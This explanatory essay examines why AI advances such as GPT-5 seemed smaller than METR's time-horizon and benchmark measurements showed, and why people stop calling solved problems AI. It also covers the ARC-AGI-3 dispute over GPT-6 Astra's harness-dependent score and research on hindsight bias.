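Vinsel assumes that somebody decides to adopt the tool. When an employer imposes one, he says, the manager is really the adopter. The AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results are harder to fit into this account, because people who read them never had to try anything out. In Pew's February survey, 60 percent of American adults said they read these summaries, more than said they used a chatbot. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had ever read one.

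## Why did later gains in AI seem smaller than they measured?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. On the one common measure that covers both models, GPT-5 could handle programming tasks about 25 times as long as those GPT-4 could. Most commentators still called it a disappointment, and several took it as a sign that AI had stopped improving quickly.

### The reception of GPT-5

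*New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The Obsolete newsletter essay *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes both headlines to dispute them. The journalist Read, in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, thought many users seemed "bored or annoyed", much as people are for a few days after Facebook changes its layout. The columnist Klein (2025), by contrast, was full of wonder at GPT-5 in *Living with ChatGPT already feels normal*, and suspected that the future always feels "too normal to notice how strange our world has become".

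Some of the annoyance had little to do with how capable the model was. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning. The router, the software that decides which version of the model answers a question, failed immediately. OpenAI then gave paying users their old models back. Over 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o.

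Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The blogger Zvi wrote in his post *GPT-5* that the botched launch might give decision-makers a very false impression that AI was not progressing.

### Comparing two leaps

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To capture progress as people had perceived it, Epoch looked for tests that AI researchers cited widely in each period and that the earlier model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains in both periods.

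Epoch needed different tests for the two periods because the old ones had run out of room. By 2025 other OpenAI models were scoring 93 percent on MMLU, a quiz of general knowledge, and 99 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Obsolete gives some of the scores:

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
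| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Difficult mathematics problems | – | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | About 97% (GPT-5 Pro) |

On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the failure rate threefold, to 33%, and GPT-5 cut it fivefold, to under 7%. Progress looks as if it slowed because the score rose 67 points with GPT-4 and only 26 with GPT-5.

Epoch concedes that raw percentage points are a poor unit for this reason, and that comparing progress across different tests is subjective. For three of its tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions instead, which probably understates the gain to GPT-5. Also, if a test qualifies because the earlier model did badly on it, there is always room for a large gain, so the comparison is better evidence that neither leap was small than of which was larger.

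### A yardstick in human working time

To compare all three models, Epoch turned to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the time where it has no reliable timing. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

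P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model works alone.

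On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon rose 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both work out to a doubling every six to seven months, so the rate of improvement had not fallen.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of many models. GPT-4's estimate fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, a 61-fold difference. METR did not retest GPT-3, so the two leaps can't be compared on the new tasks.

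Critics doubt that the horizon reflects real work well. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to treat 214 minutes as the length of job one can safely give GPT-5. They matter less for comparing models, since METR gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same tasks.

### Why a large gain could look small

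OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users could experience the gain in small steps. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and says that none of them had seemed worthy of the GPT-5 name. In METR's January figures, o3, which came out four months before GPT-5, has a horizon of 121 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's but only 1.8 times as long as o3's. To someone who had tried every release, the improvement would have felt closer to 1.8 times, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on leaps and steps.

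Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued at the time that progress had felt slower because releases were so frequent. OpenAI's rivals were also releasing models often. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model scored in about the same range as the latest models from Google and xAI on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

This explains the reaction of commentators better than that of ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone was using o1 and its successors, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Most people went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so they should have noticed a bigger jump than the experts did.

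Users may not have noticed GPT-5's gains because GPT-4o already did their everyday tasks well. A person who wants a recipe or a polite email gains little from a model that can finish a three-hour programming job. Researchers could test this by showing people unlabelled answers from both models, some to their own everyday questions and some to hard technical ones. If this explanation is right, people would clearly prefer GPT-5's answers to the hard questions but only slightly prefer its answers to their own.

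The closest thing to such a test is LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Interconnects reports that GPT-5 ranked first there in every category. So voters could tell some difference, but ranking first does not show how big the difference was.

Everyday life also still had tasks that were hard for AI. In 2026 OpenAI built a test from errands that users wished an assistant could do, such as finding a kindergarten after a move. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80 percent. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the results suggest that in 2025 many people were not yet giving ChatGPT the errands on which they would have noticed a better model.

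The newsletters Obsolete and Understanding AI agree that people expected too much of GPT-5, but disagree about why. Obsolete blames Altman, who had said that the model scared him. Understanding AI thinks OpenAI did nothing special to raise hopes, and that the name raised them because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a landmark. It thinks OpenAI should have given the GPT-5 name to o1, which was a dramatic improvement.

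If the name mattered most, a strong model with a modest name should have been well received. That fits o3, which according to Obsolete caused something like a small GPT-4 moment when OpenAI announced it in December 2024. GPT-4.5 is the reverse case. Altman introduced it in February 2025 as a "giant, expensive model" that would not do especially well on tests, and it still disappointed people. Two launches can't settle the matter, but they suggest that low expectations are not enough to make a weak model look good.

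Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that people were disappointed because progress really had slowed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI made them bigger and trained them on more text, in a stage called pre-training. After GPT-4, he wrote, this brought diminishing returns, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task. He thought this would raise test scores and improve products gradually, without the large practical leaps of earlier years.

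Later data support the first half of his argument. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that do not use reasoning. But reasoning models depend heavily on post-training, so the same figures count against the second half. Epoch AI also finds that the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, so GPT-5 came out during a period of unusually fast progress.

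Marcus told Newport in an interview that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models. An index of test scores can't answer this point because it doesn't measure how useful the models are to companies.

### Where the yardstick runs out

| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
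| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | – | May 2026, after the correction |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to one half only near the end of the data, and flattening the curve pushes that point further out. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

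GPT-5's 214 minutes is therefore not exactly comparable with the later figures, but the error is small next to the trend. Lowering GPT-5's figure by the full 20 percent would give a horizon of about 171 minutes, still some 49 times GPT-4's.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, is wide because METR can locate a model's limit only with tasks that the model fails, and it has few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

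Because there are so few hard tasks, minor choices in the analysis change the result a great deal. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. When METR instead counted the model as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply and so reach a 50 percent success rate at a shorter task length.

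In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore means it had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. That result is at least 4.5 times GPT-5's, and the true ratio could be much higher.

Specialists had trouble keeping up too. Early in 2026, a METR researcher forecast how good AI would become at software engineering. The trend at that point implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

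### The slowdown verdicts a year later

The claim that AI had hit a wall in 2025 was wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements on longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly ten times GPT-5's figure from 13 months earlier, though the tasks differ and the account is second-hand.

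Newport's doubts about practical usefulness have held up better. The new METR study also covered work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder for tasks that call for judgment.

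OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate had doubled in seven months, but agents still completed about half of real research tasks lasting a few hours, whereas they reached that rate on METR's tasks lasting about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month. A user who was unimpressed in 2025 may have been judging something that METR's tasks did not measure.

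Read took GPT-5 as support for the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that view, did not welcome this kind of support. They noticed a surge of interest in their essay after the release and called it strange. They asked how reliable people's evidence had been if one product update could change their minds about where AI is heading. They also said a breakthrough should not count against them, because their thesis is about how AI spreads.

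By that standard, the models of 2026 do not refute them. The speed at which AI changes work does bear on their view, and the evidence from AI companies is mixed. OpenAI's researchers still do much of the work that its agents might be expected to do. But after investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the test scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

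## Why do people stop calling a solved problem AI?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as artificial intelligence once machines have it. Some people accept that a machine has done something hard, then decide that the task never needed intelligence or that the machine isn't really AI. The people who shrugged at GPT-5, by contrast, thought it had improved too little.

### Where the idea comes from

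In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop thinking of it as essential to real thought. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and called it Tesler's Theorem, which says that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, a page of notes on his career, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so have to find another word for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

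The popular version of Tesler's remark is about the label "AI", while his original is about what counts as intelligence. Someone can keep calling a chess program AI while denying that it is intelligent.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that each time a computer did something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. She also noted that other fields absorbed the practical successes, which left AI researchers with the problems they had not yet solved. She called this an "odd paradox". Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

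Writers often credit John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, with the line "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The usual sources are recollections that colleagues published after his death in 2011, such as a 2012 column by Moshe Vardi in *Communications of the ACM*. These recollections do not seem to be based on anything McCarthy published. He may well have said it, but the exact wording is uncertain and the date is unknown.

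All of these people worked in AI or wrote about it sympathetically, and none of them counted cases.

### Four possible causes

At least four things could produce the pattern:

- **Lost mystery.** Once people know how a program works, it seems like mere machinery.
- **Redefinition.** People revise their idea of intelligence so that it excludes what machines can do.
- **Renaming.** Researchers and companies call their work something else, to win funding or protect their reputations.
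- **A narrow solution.** Somebody finds a way to do the task without general ability, so the achievement really does mean less than people had expected.

People are mistaken when they revise a definition only to exclude machines, but not when they downgrade an achievement because a narrow method was enough for it.

There is some evidence that knowing more about AI makes it seem less magical. Tully (2025) reports in the *Journal of Marketing* that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. They are more likely to find it magical when a program does something that people once thought required human traits, whereas better-informed people see that the program can do the task without those traits. The study compares different people, so it doesn't show that a person becomes less impressed as they learn more.

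### Chess

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess. He expected that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human player unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might find chess boring.

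In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, so Hofstadter had been wrong to guess that a program this good would be able to do other things too. He had already changed his mind the year before, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because he learns nothing from it about how people play.

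People stop calling a solved problem AI mostly because the solution turns out to be narrow. Skill at chess had seemed a sign of wider ability because in people it often is, but IBM's Deep Blue played chess well without that wider ability. Renaming also played some part, since IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. But specialists never dropped the label, and AI textbooks still teach the search methods that chess programs use.

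The loss of mystery explains less, because Shannon published the basic method for computer chess 47 years before Kasparov lost, and people kept treating chess as a test of intelligence in the meantime. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, fits this explanation somewhat better. It learned chess by playing against itself, its makers could not fully explain its moves, and newspapers readily called it AI. But DeepMind had presented it as AI at a time when the term was useful for marketing.

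### Reading letters

Hofstadter once described the central problem of AI as the question "What is the letter 'a'?", since people can recognize an *a* in typefaces they have never seen. Ordinary character recognition is easier, and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks developed at Bell Labs to read handwritten amounts on cheques. By some estimates, these systems read more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

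Few bank customers called this AI, but understanding the method can't be the reason. Nobody had explained it to them, and neural networks are harder to explain than chess search. Most probably never knew that a machine was reading the cheque. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI, gave a simpler explanation in 2006, which is that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common enough. This is the normalization of use and attention described in earlier sections.

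Some work stopped being called AI because researchers renamed it, which mattered less in the case of chess. During the "AI winters", when funders lost faith in the field, some researchers avoided the term. In 2005 John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that computer scientists had done so for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Phillips titled her 1999 MIT thesis on AI start-ups *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

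From about 2000, websites tested whether visitors were human by asking them to type out distorted characters that software could not read. In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest of them with 99.8 percent accuracy, and websites increasingly turned to other checks. Nobody accused the websites of moving the goalposts, because they wanted to separate people from machines and distorted characters no longer did that.

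### Conversation that passes for human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing meant to test ordinary human intelligence, including its mistakes. Kabbach thinks programs like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass, because their makers want them to be exceptionally good and correct.

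The same year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of young person, and it did much worse without that instruction. Kabbach had accepted that someone could train a model to make normal human mistakes, so the result fits his account of the obstacle better than it fits his forecast.

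Hardly anyone stopped calling chatbots AI after that. Most people now use the term to mean chatbots, so the popular version of Tesler's Theorem is wrong here. Tesler's own version fits better, since many people who call ChatGPT AI still deny that it is intelligent.

Some people have a good reason to stop calling a solved problem AI, because a narrow program can sometimes solve it. In Jones and Bergen's study, people mistook ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned their statements back into questions, for a human in 23 percent of its conversations. Fooling someone for five minutes evidently depends partly on how easily people are fooled. But narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because the language models that hold these conversations also write programs and solve mathematics problems.

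No one has explained in detail how a large language model arrives at an answer, either. People dismiss it with a summary instead. The psychologist Benoît Monin recalls hearing after each new advance that it was "just mimicry and pattern matching", and points out that people learn by imitation too (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Of the three cases, this one looks most like redefinition.

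### What people call essentially human

Monin and his fellow psychologist Erik Santoro tested something close to redefinition in experiments at Stanford University. They had noticed that when AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, was beating the world's best players of the board game Go, people sounded defensive and tended to start talking about what AI could not yet do.

The researchers began with 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language, doing computations and recognizing faces. The other ten were "distinctive" to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. The 200 people they asked rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

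About 800 people then read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants in total. In the later ones, they checked whether people were reacting to any humanlike thing that wasn't human, or were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the effect persisted. Mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

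Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would see the attributes they share with machines as less central to human nature, but this did not happen. People gave more weight to love and humour but, as Santoro put it, did not downgrade logic just because they were no longer the best at it. Santoro and Monin call their result the "AI effect", but it differs slightly from Tesler's. They measured what people think makes someone human and did not ask whether a machine that uses logic is intelligent.

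Participants gave their ratings just after reading, in the months before ChatGPT became famous. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would still react the same way. The list may also be out of date. Having a personality counted as distinctively human, but thousands of people have since petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, partly because they missed its personality.

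Some people do the opposite. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, when a machine shows social and emotional skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to it, then rate real people as less human and treat them worse. This did not happen when the machine had abilities no human could have. Perhaps people defend the boundary between humans and machines when AI seems alien and let it blur when AI seems like a companion, though no experiment seems to have compared the two reactions directly.

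People also seem to judge work by who made it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed identical public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, randomly crediting them to either an AI system or a human professional. People found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI. Because the slogans were the same, their quality can't explain the difference.

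Santoro and Monin compare this to arithmetic, which they say stopped being a way to show true intelligence once people had pocket calculators. They give no data, and intelligence tests support the claim only weakly. The Wechsler scales, among the most widely used, still include mental arithmetic. The 2003 children's edition moved it out of the core subtests, but that was thirty years after pocket calculators became common, and the publisher may have had other reasons.

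Calculation is a better-documented case, and it lost its prestige before machines could do it. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994), argues that eighteenth-century thinkers treated calculation as a model of intelligence and that by the early nineteenth century it had become drudgery. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced huge mathematical tables by dividing the labour so finely that most of his workers needed only to add and subtract. If Daston is right, calculation lost its prestige when people learned that it could be broken into simple steps.

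### Is moving the goalposts a mistake?

People who complain about moved goalposts are making an argument that has roughly these steps:

1. Before machines could do a task, people agreed that doing it would show intelligence.
2. A machine now does the task.
3. Nobody has learned anything new about the task, except that a machine can do it.
4. So people who deny that the machine is intelligent have changed the standard merely to avoid the conclusion.

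The evidence that people changed their minds about what counts as AI is often weak. "People" usually means a few quoted experts, and those who complain about moved goalposts rarely show that the same person held both views. Asking people today what they used to think does not settle the question, because hindsight bias can distort their memories.

But people usually object to step 3. Solving a task can teach people that it was a poor measure, and they may have had no way to know that beforehand. Before Deep Blue, every good chess player anyone had met was a person, with a person's other abilities.

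Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Call general intelligence G and success at the task X:

P(G | X) = P(X | G)P(G) / [P(X | G)P(G) + P(X | not G)P(not G)]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain machine has general intelligence, and that such a machine would succeed 90 percent of the time. If she believes a narrow machine would succeed only 1 percent of the time, then success should raise her estimate from 10 to 91 percent. Now suppose she finds out how the machine works and realizes that half of all narrow machines could do the same. Her estimate should then be 17 percent. She has changed her mind about what the task shows, and she has a reason for it. (The numbers are invented.)

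GPT-6 Astra's scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, are a real example. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent, but was concerned that models might have been exposed to older flaws. Astra scored 39 percent on a version built only from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but anyone who had taken the perfect score to mean that Astra had mastered the skill had good reason to reconsider.

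A determined sceptic can give this reply whatever a machine does, by saying that the task must not have needed intelligence after all. Nothing could then ever count as evidence that a machine is intelligent.

A sceptic who replies that the test was a poor measure of intelligence should be able to say what the machine still lacks and name something else that it will therefore fail to do. Critics of Deep Blue could do this easily, since it couldn't play draughts. The reply also gets weaker as a single machine passes more tests of different kinds, because a narrow machine is unlikely to pass all of them, even if each is a poor measure on its own.

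### ARC-AGI-3

A dispute of this kind arose in September 2026 involving ARC-AGI, a series of tests created by the AI researcher François Chollet and run by ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, AI systems were already scoring near the maximum on the first two versions when the third came out in March.

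ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. Players have to discover the rules, and even the goal, by trying things out. Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve all of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people would probably look back and conclude that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model.

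*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives two scores because the organization connected the model to the games in two ways. With the software it uses for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

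ARC Prize called this a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize had given people some reason to conclude that a machine that needed fewer moves than people did would count as AGI. Before Astra, it had written on its website that we could declare AGI once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April it published the records of 458 human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, with the remark "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize also admits that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

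Other statements support ARC Prize. When it previewed the games, it said that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). That makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It was already working on a fourth version and planning a fifth when the best AI systems scored below 1 percent, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* had described ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar for AI to clear, not a test of whether a system is AGI.

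ARC Prize also says that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. It announced further versions in advance and gave a reason, so the charge of moving the goalposts mostly fails, though it promised too much in the sentence about learning efficiency.

Outside evidence supports its caution. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so even the lower of Astra's scores was an eightfold improvement. Yet both models scored about 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. If the games measured general ability well, one would expect the index to have risen too.

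ARC Prize's position has a weakness, however. According to TBPN Digest, the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps between humans and AI to test. When that happens depends partly on the testers' inventiveness, and a clever enough team might always find another gap. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a successor, GPT-6.2, at 100 percent, and four other models released since Astra above 96 percent.

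Other testers are looking for gaps in what models can do with easier material. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announces a Google test of 544 elementary questions that a model must answer correctly every time, including slight variations of them. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google says it made the test because models already excel at complex mathematics, coding and science, while most existing tests measure their best performance. People in 1980 might have been surprised that a machine could pass a hard exam before an easy one.

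### When everything became AI

Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, companies have been adding the AI label to products instead of removing it. Samsung sells a washing machine as the Bespoke AI Laundry Combo, and software firms advertise "AI-powered" character recognition, a technology people had stopped calling AI in the 1990s. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for falsely claiming to use AI.

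The practice is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40 percent of them.

Of the four causes, only renaming easily explains the reversal. Reading a cheque is no more mysterious than it was in 1998 and needs no more general ability, but the AI label now attracts funders, whereas it once put them off. The word is therefore a poor guide to what people think machines can do, and polls that use it are harder to compare over time. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 about the increased use of AI in daily life, some may have been thinking of robots. By 2026, the same words could have brought to mind a chatbot, a search summary or a washing machine.

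## Why do advances in AI look obvious afterwards?

Critics of Deep Blue played down its victory by saying chess had never needed intelligence. Other people accept that an advance is real and important but say anyone could have seen it coming. Sometimes they are right, but people who know how something turned out tend to believe it was more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

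### A war in Nepal

The classic experiments on hindsight are in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He chose the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, because his students were unlikely to know about it. They read a passage of about 150 words that described advantages on each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

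In the main version, 100 students in Jerusalem were split into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one. All the students then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

| Outcome | Average probability, readers given no outcome | Average probability, readers told that this outcome happened |
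|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won the real war, so three of the four groups had read a false outcome, and it influenced them too. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, readers gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

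The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those who knew no outcome and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

A higher estimate can be reasonable, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won might conclude that they had been stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff admits that nobody can say what the right probability is for a war that happened once. So he asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. The effect nearly vanished for the Gurkha war, which Fischhoff attributed to chance. Another group, asked to guess how uninformed students had answered, overestimated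 by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), had 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference. Its effect, pooled across all comparisons, was about a fifth as large as in the successful replication. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias in two different designs. The bias is probably real, but its size in stories like the one about Nepal is uncertain.

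### What "I knew it all along" can mean

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three mistakes people make when they look back on an event. For example, a forecaster might think back to July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. She may remember giving this result better odds than she did, think it was inevitable, or believe she could have foreseen it.

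Researchers measure these mistakes differently. To detect misremembering, they need the original forecast to compare with the one people remember. In 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower odds to events they believed had not. To measure how inevitable or foreseeable an event seems, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with statements such as "no different outcome was possible" or statements that the event was easy to predict.

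The three mistakes tend to occur together. Someone who is sure she foresaw the medal will probably also think it was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for separating the three as sparse.

One theory is that events come to seem inevitable mainly because people can explain them. The better the explanation, the more certain the event seems to have been, and even a surprise can come to look predictable once people can explain it. Advances in AI often come with a short explanation, such as that the company built a bigger model. That explanation may make a surprising result look predictable within days, but a bigger model doesn't guarantee such a result. GPT-4.5 was also a bigger model, and it disappointed people.

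### A bad memory and a moved baseline

Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with a shifting baseline because both can make an advance seem unremarkable. Hindsight bias distorts what people think they expected, while a shifting baseline changes what they now find unusual.

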